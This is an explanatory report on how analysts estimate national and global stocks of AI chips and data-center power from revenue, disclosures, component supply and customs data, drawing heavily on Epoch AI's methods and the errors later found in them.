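# Estimating National Stocks of AI Chips and Data-Center Capacity from Public Sources

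## What is counted when a country's AI compute is estimated

A country's AI compute is the combined computing power of the specialized chips on its territory that train AI models and run them for users (inference). This total limits the AI work that companies can do there. Analysts usually state it as a number of chips, as the equivalent number of one well-known chip, or as megawatts of electrical power.

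Governments want national figures mainly because of export controls and scarcity. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and judging the effect of the restrictions requires some idea of how many chips China has despite them. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. No government publishes a full count, and chip makers do not consistently disclose exact sales. Epoch AI, a research institute that produces many of the estimates in use, writes in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that public data on total capacity "can be fragmented and incomplete". The gaps for China are so wide that Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the systems they could verify as a lower bound. Analysts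 have to infer the totals from partial evidence, and the result depends heavily on what they decide to count.

### Chips, servers, clusters and data centers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the most common; others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A server holds several of these chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, typically comes eight to a server, while the later NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs in one rack. A cluster is a group of servers connected so that they can work on the same job. A data center is the building or campus that houses servers and supplies them with power and cooling. It may hold several clusters, as well as computers not used for AI.

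An analyst who counts servers as chips is off by a factor of eight, or 72 for the larger racks. The word "GPU" also has more than one meaning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell-generation GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, so the figure was 3 million chips in the usual sense.

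### Stock and flow

A stock is all the working AI chips in a country on a given date. A flow is the number of chips added to the stock, or sold by a maker, in a given period. The two grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured by computing power, tripled in 2025, while the flow of new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. A tripling means that two-thirds of the computing power in the stock at the end of 2025 was added that year.

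An accounting identity links stock and flow:

**stock today = earlier stock + legal imports + domestic production + smuggled arrivals − re-exports − retirements**

Most countries produce no AI chips and get most of theirs through legal imports. China is the main exception, and "domestic" needs a careful definition there. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI's central estimate is about 800,000. The gap may exist because the official figure covers only chips made entirely within China, whereas Huawei had relied on dies imported from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In the identity, an Ascend that Huawei assembles from an imported die is counted once, as domestic production.

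Smuggled chips are too numerous to leave out of estimates for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that would make them roughly a third of the country's total computing power at the end of 2025. Re-exports can also distort estimates for other countries. The same report describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, and where the other 50,000 went is unproven. If they left the region, an estimate based on imports alone is too high for the region by that number, and if they went to China, the estimate for China is too low by the same number.

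Subtracting retired chips is the easiest step to neglect. AI chips probably last three to six years, and Epoch AI does not subtract those that owners have scrapped. The resulting error is tolerable for the world total because capacity is growing quickly. By Epoch AI's count, it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace chips at least three years old make up less than 3 percent of today's computing power. The error is larger for a country whose stock grows more slowly. If the stock only doubles each year, chips at least three years old make up an eighth of its computing power. They make up an even larger share of the number of chips, because older models are less powerful.

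An error in any of these flows also carries over into later estimates of the stock. If an analyst assigns a 2023 shipment to the wrong country, the chips stay in the wrong country's stock until they wear out.

### Sold, delivered, installed, switched on

Data sources count chips at different stages between manufacture and use. Factory estimates cover production. Company accounts record sales, which analysts convert into units mostly by dividing revenue by an average price. The Chinese designer Cambricon reported producing 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436. Epoch AI aims to count chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready for installation, though the available evidence varies by maker. Delivered chips may still be unused because they lack a building, a network or a power connection.

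Delays between delivery and first use matter more when the stock of chips is growing. If the stock triples every year at a steady pace, a three-month delay leaves about 24 percent of the delivered computing power idle at any moment. A count of deliveries and a survey of running data centers can therefore differ by that much even when both are accurate.

### Located, owned and used

A chip can be located in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, counted by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Neither Chinese share includes the capacity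 that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. A US rule of 16 November 2026 addresses such rentals by giving cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences proving that they serve no restricted users, according to seldon.report's news digest *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). Unless qualified, a country's stock means the chips located there.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different models is like adding up trucks and bicycles, so analysts convert them into a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI defines it by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format that developers now use widely for both training and inference:

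**H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)**

The ratings are "dense", meaning they leave out the extra speed that some makers advertise for skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

For the H100 itself the rating is about 1,980 trillion operations per second. The rating of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules for China, often appears in another form. US export rules use "total processing performance", which multiplies operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in the format. The H20 scores 2,368. Dividing by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and dividing that by 1,980 gives 0.15 H100e. The same division works for the main Chinese chips, from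 ratings that Epoch AI has collected:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e per chip | H100e of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 | 28,000–40,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.76–0.81 | 76,000–81,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 | 26,000 |

These inputs are less precise than they look. Huawei sells several variants of the 910B with different speeds. It has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Public figures for the Siyuan 590 are inconsistent. The 8-bit rating of 512 trillion gives 0.26 H100e, a total processing performance of 4,493 from the brokerage Bernstein gives 0.28, and a 16-bit rating of 345 trillion, doubled as for the 910C, gives 0.35. The choice of number format hardly matters for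 most chips, because speed doubles as the number of bits halves, but it changes the estimate for the Siyuan 590 by about a third.

China's share of the world total is larger by chip count than by computing power, because it imported many H20s, which are much less powerful than H100s. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI converts to around 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e per chip, that is nearly 1.5 million physical chips.

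### Where the unit fails

The H100e leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's rated operations per second but slightly more bandwidth, at about 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Bandwidth matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token. When few people are using the chip, reading that data takes up most of the time, so extra arithmetic speed doesn't help.

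By a rough calculation, an H20 produces more text than an H100 when each serves fewer than about 44 requests at once. The calculation assumes a model that fits on one chip, with one byte per parameter and two operations per parameter for each token. It also assumes that the chip reads the parameters once for all the requests it is serving at that moment. On these assumptions the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 300, so with several hundred requests the H100 has the nearly sevenfold lead that the ratings imply. Including the memory traffic for each user's earlier conversation would favor the H20 further. Arithmetic is more often the limit in training and in reading long prompts, where counting an H20 as 0.15 H100e is more accurate. A stock of H20s is thus much more useful for serving users than its H100e total indicates.

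Chips also reach their rated speed only if the software and the connections between them can keep every processor busy. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured in rated operations, but cautions that for this reason the ranking may not hold for real work.

### The Inference Performance Index

Li's *Inference Performance Index*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, proposes an alternative unit, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip of the Blackwell generation. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison, and estimates how much work a chip can do when it runs AI models for users. On the modeled "agentic" workloads, where an AI system carries out long tasks in many steps, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Those figures come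 from the summary in a company blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). According to the post, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same generation of silicon. The difference comes from the wiring, which H100e figures do not take into account.

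Suppose one country has a million H100s and another has 400,000 GB300s. Both have a million H100e, but the second country has ten times the capacity of the first on the index.

The choice of measure also affects the estimated growth rate. Li combined the index with chip sales in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* and compared that increase with 2.6× growth in 8-bit computing power. At these rates, agentic capacity doubles about every five and a half months and 8-bit computing power about every nine. The world's stock could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work per unit of rated computing power as a year earlier.

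Measurements by others support this. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures how many AI coding agents a system can support at an acceptable speed by replaying recordings of such agents' work. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 has a 20-fold lead on this test over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That is well below 25 but much closer to 25 than to 2.5.

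The index's drawback is that inference capacity is not a fixed property of a chip. In one benchmark that Nexithon Technologies describes, an Nvidia rack serving 1,536 requests at once produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. In another test, adding a layer of shared storage raised the output of an eight-GPU server 3.7-fold with the same chips. Anyone who states a national stock in terms of inference capacity must therefore choose a workload, a speed target and software, and revise the figure when any of them changes. Converting chips to H100e requires only a data sheet. H100e remains the better unit for recording how much hardware a country has, but it is a poor one for comparing what two different stocks can do.

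### Power and capacity

Electricity is the other common measure, and here too the same word covers different quantities. IT power is what the computing equipment alone draws. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio between them:

**PUE = facility power ÷ IT power**

A site where all the electricity went to computing equipment would have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1. Many chip databases count only the chips' power, using thermal design power, which is roughly the most electricity a chip can draw continuously. Epoch AI multiplies this figure by the number of chips and warns that a data center typically draws about twice the result.

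A data center draws about twice the design power of its AI chips. This ratio is higher than the site's PUE, which is total site power divided by IT power, because IT power also includes the rest of the server hardware and the network. An H100 has a design power of 700 watts, so 100,000 of them account for 70 megawatts and their site for about 140. If the site's PUE is 1.25, IT power is 112 megawatts, of which 42 go to ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment. The remaining 28 megawatts of site power go to cooling and losses. An analyst who divided the site's 140 megawatts by 700 watts would report 200,000 chips, twice the actual number.

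Announced megawatts also need to be labeled by project stage, because some projects are never completed. Planned capacity has been announced or contracted. Permitted capacity has official approval for construction or for its power supply. Built capacity has its halls, transformers and cooling in place, and energized capacity has live power. Even an energized hall may not have its chips yet. In November 2026 the Japanese investment company SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to cancel 13 gigawatts of gas turbines it had reserved for AI data centers, according to seldon.report's *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* (2026). Those turbines could have powered about 9 million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts of facility power each.

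Projects that go ahead can miss their dates. Amazon confirmed that its New Carlisle site had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips by October 2025 and planned to have a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 714,000 in late December, with a 90% interval from 500,000 to a million. Federal Reserve staff chart planned clusters separately from existing ones, and they leave China out of the chart of planned clusters because they lack information about its projects through 2030.

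## Estimating how many AI chips have been sold worldwide

National estimates usually start from worldwide sales, because analysts know more about what a chip maker has sold than about where the chips went. The usual method starts from the revenue that chip companies report:

**chips sold = revenue from AI chips × one product's share of that revenue ÷ the product's average price**

Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this formula to Nvidia and AMD and, with changes, to Google and Cambricon. It relies on other evidence for Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia is by far the best documented of the six companies.

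### Nvidia's revenue, products and prices

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute, which covers the chips and much of the equipment around them, and networking, which covers products such as cables and switches. Its fiscal year ends in January. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024, $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. The fiscal 2023 figure is an estimate, because no split was available for that year. Compute revenue also includes software and cloud services, but these were about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so the model deducts a few percent for them.

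Each product's share of the revenue is harder to establish, because Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown by chip. Epoch AI estimates the shares from what executives say when they present results. They sometimes give precise figures, such as $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell chips in the quarter to January 2025, and nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the next quarter. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H20 brought in only $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. At $10,000 or more each, that is at most 5,000 chips.

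Where there are no such remarks, Epoch AI fills in the shares itself. To simplify, it sets sales of the L40, a lesser data-center chip, to zero, so the model counts any L40 revenue as H100 revenue. It also combines the H100 with the H200, a later version with more memory. Combining them does not distort a total in H100e, but to estimate the memory bandwidth of all chips shipped, Epoch AI has to model the switch between the two from six public data points.

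Prices come from press reports, analysts and a few statements by Nvidia. The A100 in the table is the H100's predecessor. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the Blackwell B200 and B300 that Nvidia combines with its own CPUs, mostly in racks of 72 GPUs.

| Chip | Period | Price range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
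| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| GB200 | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Some customers buy bare chips from Nvidia and others buy complete servers, which cost more per chip. By one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38 percent more than the chips in it. But most servers come from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy the chips and add the rest. According to a 2023 article, servers that Nvidia packaged itself made up 20 percent of its data-center revenue. If both figures are right, the other server parts made up only about 5.5 percent of that revenue (0.20 × 0.38 ÷ 1.38), and some of that belongs under networking. Epoch AI makes no separate correction for these parts but sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for them.

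The server premium matters more for Blackwell, because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the price of a GB200 rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimates $36,000. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue. Epoch AI's range for the GB200 allows for this, though Epoch calls the range a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of the $35,000 to $40,000 that the evidence supports.

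Epoch AI combines these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval. Prices follow a log-normal distribution, in which a price more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half the median. For the B200 in the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimated 521,000 chips, with an interval from 444,000 to 609,000. Adding up many quarters does not necessarily make the total more accurate, because a price estimate that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next.

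### One quarter worked through

Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter to January 2025. Dividing that by about $37,200, the geometric mean of the GB200 price range, gives 295,000 chips. The range runs from $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which gives between 333,000 and 262,000 chips. One B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the central estimate is roughly 750,000 H100e.

Revenue and price have to cover the same goods. If the $11 billion included the networking equipment inside the racks, the right divisor would be the full rack price per chip. SemiAnalysis's figures would then give only 224,000 to 250,000 chips.

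The last step is to divide the quarter's chips between calendar years. The fiscal quarter ran from late October to late January, and Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant throughout. About 71 percent of the quarter fell in 2024, so about 210,000 of the 295,000 chips count toward that year. Epoch AI's table lists 201,000 for the last three months of 2024. The deduction for software and cloud services explains part of the difference.

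### The check against Nvidia's own count

Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips (counted as packages) through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Its total of 6.8 million is within about 2 percent of Huang's 7 million, but its Hopper estimate is about 8 percent too high and its Blackwell estimate is 15 percent too low. In H100 equivalents, the model's total is about 7 percent too low, because each missing Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s.

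Epoch AI's Hopper estimate agrees with Nvidia's disclosure partly because the disclosure helped to set the price assumptions behind the estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the institute found a bug in its code, which had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The corrected code produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The match is therefore weak evidence that the prices are right, and the Blackwell count is the better test.

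Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap, because Huang's figure was 6 million dies and 2.54 million chips contain only 5.1 million. Epoch AI adds that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up.

Another possibility is that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's product shares imply about $126 billion. Moving $18 billion of that to Blackwell would nearly resolve both discrepancies. It would account for the missing 460,000 Blackwells and leave $108 billion for 4 million Hoppers, a plausible $27,000 each. But Blackwell's revenue would then have to be 18 percent higher than the model's figure, which is based on Nvidia remarks about the split that Epoch AI considers fairly specific.

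The model's Blackwell prices could also be too high. If price were the only cause, the average chip would have sold for about $33,400, rather than the roughly $39,400 in the model. Price alone is an unlikely explanation, because $33,400 is close to the bottom of the GB200's price range and below the GB300's. Epoch AI also prices all Blackwells as GB200s or GB300s, although Nvidia sells cheaper versions. If these made up a large share of sales, the estimated number of chips would rise, but the shortfall in computing power would shrink by less because some of them are less powerful.

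Reuters reported that analysts put 2024 shipments of the H20 at about 1 million, and the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's table add up to 963,000. This check is not independent either, because Reuters was also one of the sources for the H20's price.

### Google and AMD

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC, so the estimate uses Broadcom's revenue in place of Google's. In fiscal 2024, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and related networking products was $12.2 billion. Its executives said that custom processors made up 65 to 70 percent of this, or $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. A similar calculation puts Google's spending at about $12 billion for 2025.

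Because TPUs had no market price, Epoch AI adds up the estimated costs of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

The weak point of the estimate is the margin, which Epoch AI assumes is between 50 and 65 percent. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and $14,300 at 65 percent, so the same spending would buy 43 percent more chips at the lower margin. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a caller's suggestion in early 2026 that margins had fallen to 45 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

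Google's share of Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to isolate. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan said that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all increasing. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the next quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company also began shipping a new TPU, the 8i, in its third quarter, so analysts must re-estimate the product mix. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

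AMD reports one revenue figure for all its data-center products, which include ordinary processors as well as its Instinct AI chips. The company has said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to guess Instinct's share of data-center revenue. Its guess for the third quarter of 2025 ranged from 40 to 53 percent. The split between Instinct models is also uncertain. The El Capitan supercomputer took 44,500 MI300A chips, most of them in the second and third quarters of 2024, and Epoch AI wrote in its notes that sales then declined. Yet its January 2026 table shows MI300A sales peaking at about 52,000 in the fourth quarter.

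### Amazon, Cambricon and Huawei

Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centers, mostly on behalf of the AI company Anthropic, and does not report what it spends on them. On 5 February 2026, however, it announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running. On the accompanying call, it said "over" 1.4 million. Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025, five weeks before the announcement, and suggests an error of perhaps 10 percent. It leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence. Estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, but even a million would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

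Cambricon's annual report combines unit numbers for all its products, so Epoch AI has to separate the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, from small chips for other devices. From the report's totals and growth rates, Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon produced about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 38,900. It treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,900 as small chips. Small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 470 yuan each. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price means about 7,200 small chips. Subtracting these from total 2025 sales of 117,436 leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, or some 29,000 H100e.

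One weakness of the 2024 estimate is that it counts all of Cambricon's production as Siyuan 590s, which implies that the company made no small chips that year and sold 13,900 from inventory. Other evidence still supports the result. Outside estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80 percent, which is close to the 79.1 percent of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer. For 2025, halving Epoch AI's assumed cost for small chips would lower the estimated number of Siyuan 590s by less than 7 percent.

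For Huawei, Epoch AI compares other analysts' estimates instead of modeling revenue. The estimates for 2025 differ severalfold. The table uses Epoch AI's average conversion values of about 0.34 H100e for the 910B and 0.77 H100e for the 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not separated | not separated | 200,000 | 67,000–154,000 |
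| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bloomberg reported about 300,000 for the 910C alone, half of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because the firm knows the industry well and publishes far more detail, whereas the other estimates appear only in news reports. The choice affects estimated computing power more than the chip count. SemiAnalysis counts 15 percent more chips than Bernstein but over 40 percent more computing power, since more of its chips are 910Cs.

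Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2025. Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's estimates both fall below that range, though the Commerce Department's may cover only chips made entirely within China. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty around one analyst's view of Huawei and is too narrow to represent the disagreement among these estimates. Epoch AI warns against taking its intervals for Huawei's unit numbers too literally. Estimates for 2024 differ mostly on shipments of the 910B, which three sources put at 400,000 to 450,000 and the *Financial Times* puts at 200,000.

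### Checking the totals against components

Every advanced AI chip needs a processor die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die. TSMC joins them on a thin layer of silicon in a packaging process called CoWoS. Few companies supply these parts, so analysts can ask whether the world made enough of them for the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this check among the purposes of its data on components:

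**share of supply used = chips made × amount of the component per chip ÷ total supply of the component**

If the estimated number of chips would require more than 100 percent of a component's supply, the chip count or another input is wrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports the combined shares used by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. These companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, and about 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded it. At that level, the chip count could rise by only about a fifth before demand exceeded supply. They also used nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, which leaves almost no room for a higher count. They used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the dies, so wafer supply does little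 to limit the estimate.

The supply figures are estimates too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the component data estimates packaging capacity by drawing a straight line between year-end figures from industry reports. It estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's revenue by that supplier's market share. The quarterly HBM results are uncertain, but their total for 2025 roughly matches the $35 billion that the memory maker Micron gives for the world market. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for TSMC's most advanced wafers are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter.

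Timing complicates the comparison because a chip sold in one quarter may contain memory from the previous quarter. Epoch AI assumes a lag of eight weeks for memory and packaging and assigns two-thirds of the demand to the earlier quarter. In the model, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory cost about $2.3 billion, of which roughly $1.6 billion counts toward the second quarter. Price estimates range from $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the true cost could be up to a third lower or higher.

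A production count based on components would include chips that have not been sold yet. Reuters reported that Nvidia was holding about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $8.8 billion of finished goods at production cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of that to GPUs. If these GPUs were all B200s, which cost about $6,400 each to make, there would be about a million of them.

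The check is better at detecting large overcounts than small ones or undercounts, because leftover components may have gone to other buyers. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, just as new US export controls closed that market.

### Errors that came to light

Amazon's disclosure revealed the largest known error in Epoch AI's data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) had estimated that Amazon would have 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 2.5 million. It estimated, partly from satellite images, that two large sites held about 1.3 million chips, and assumed that these sites made up about half of the total. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut the figure to 1.4 million.

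Morgan Stanley had already made a better estimate, using TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s in 2025. You et al. mentioned this forecast but thought it too low. Epoch AI now puts the 2025 figure at about 1.1 million.

The general component check would probably have missed the error, because the extra memory would have fallen within the uncertainty in the supply figures. A Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100, which has 80 gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory for 1.1 million nonexistent chips would have cost about $1.3 billion, or 2.5 percent of HBM sales in 2024 and 2025.

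For Google's chips, by contrast, Epoch AI's earlier estimate was nearly right about the number of units but too low on computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when production switched from one TPU to the next. It reports that its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 percent. The difference arises because newer TPUs deliver much more computing power per dollar. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the older v5e at $2,700 each, or 74,000 H100e, but only 244,000 of the newer v6e at $4,100 each, or 226,000 H100e. Dating the switch a few months too late therefore hardly affects the estimated number of chips but substantially understates their computing power.

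### The world total

Epoch AI published its first total, more than 15 million H100e, on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, but its written methodology gives a total only through the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e.

The parts roughly add up to this figure. Epoch AI's table from late January 2026 sums to 18.1 million, but it still contains the Trainium2 error and lacks most of the fourth quarter of 2025 for Nvidia, Google and AMD. The data-graphics site Voronoi gives complete shipments for that quarter, totaling 4.5 million H100e. The second column corrects the Trainium2 count and adds the missing shipments.

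| Designer | Late January 2026 table (million H100e) | Corrected, to the end of 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Google | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| AMD | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 18.1 | 20.5 |

Nvidia makes up about two-thirds of the total, so the world figure is more reliable than most of its parts. Lowering the estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 1.1 million, or 44 percent, reduced the world total by only about 4 percent. A 15 percent error in Nvidia's figure would change the total by 2 million H100e, nearly three times Huawei's entire contribution. Uncertainty about Huawei's Ascend chips matters far more for China, where Huawei is a leading supplier.

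The total leaves out chips from several companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. It also leaves out Meta's own chips, though Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Epoch AI believes that the omitted chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. If so, the full figure for the end of 2025 was at most about 22 million H100e. Assuming that chips take three months to go into operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in use at that time.

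As a rough projection, total sales would have reached about 34 million H100e by the end of September 2026 if shipments had stayed at their late-2025 level. If shipments had kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the total would be about 42 million. The higher figure fits the TPU data better because it implies shipments of about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The 2 million from TPUs would be 22 percent of that, the same share as in late 2025.

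## Working out which countries the chips went to

Chip makers' accounts support a world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 but contain little information about where the chips are. To divide the total among countries, analysts use customs records, which track goods across borders, or company disclosures, which track sales to buyers. Customs records are better for estimating how many chips are located in a country, while disclosures are better for estimating how many its companies own.

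### What a customs code records

When goods cross a border, the trader declares their value, their quantity or weight, the countries involved and a code from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification that nearly all customs authorities share. The first six digits have the same meaning everywhere, and each country can add more for its own tariffs and statistics. An HS code identifies a kind of product, such as a processor or a computer, and takes no account of computing speed. A bare AI chip can therefore have the same code as the controller in a washing machine. Four codes are the most relevant to AI hardware:

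| HS code | Category | AI hardware it can include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| 8473.30 | Parts of computers | Boards and modules that carry AI chips | Ordinary motherboards and other components |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some accelerators and servers | Other add-on equipment |

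US officials had to work around these codes in January 2026, when they put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. The tariff note, which the Mexican customs broker Gomsa (2026) published, lists codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 but limits the tariff to products that are, or contain, a logic chip with certain technical parameters. Importers therefore have to check the chip's performance as well as the code to know whether the tariff applies.

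The tariff note omits 8542.31, but OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a summary from a trade-data site, uses that code as a stand-in for AI chips. It reports world imports of $304 billion under the code in 2023. Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea led the ranking, and the US share was small. Even if all the chips behind Nvidia's $38.9 billion of compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2024 had crossed one border under this code, they would have been only about an eighth of the total. The ranking mostly reflects the locations of electronics factories and trading hubs.

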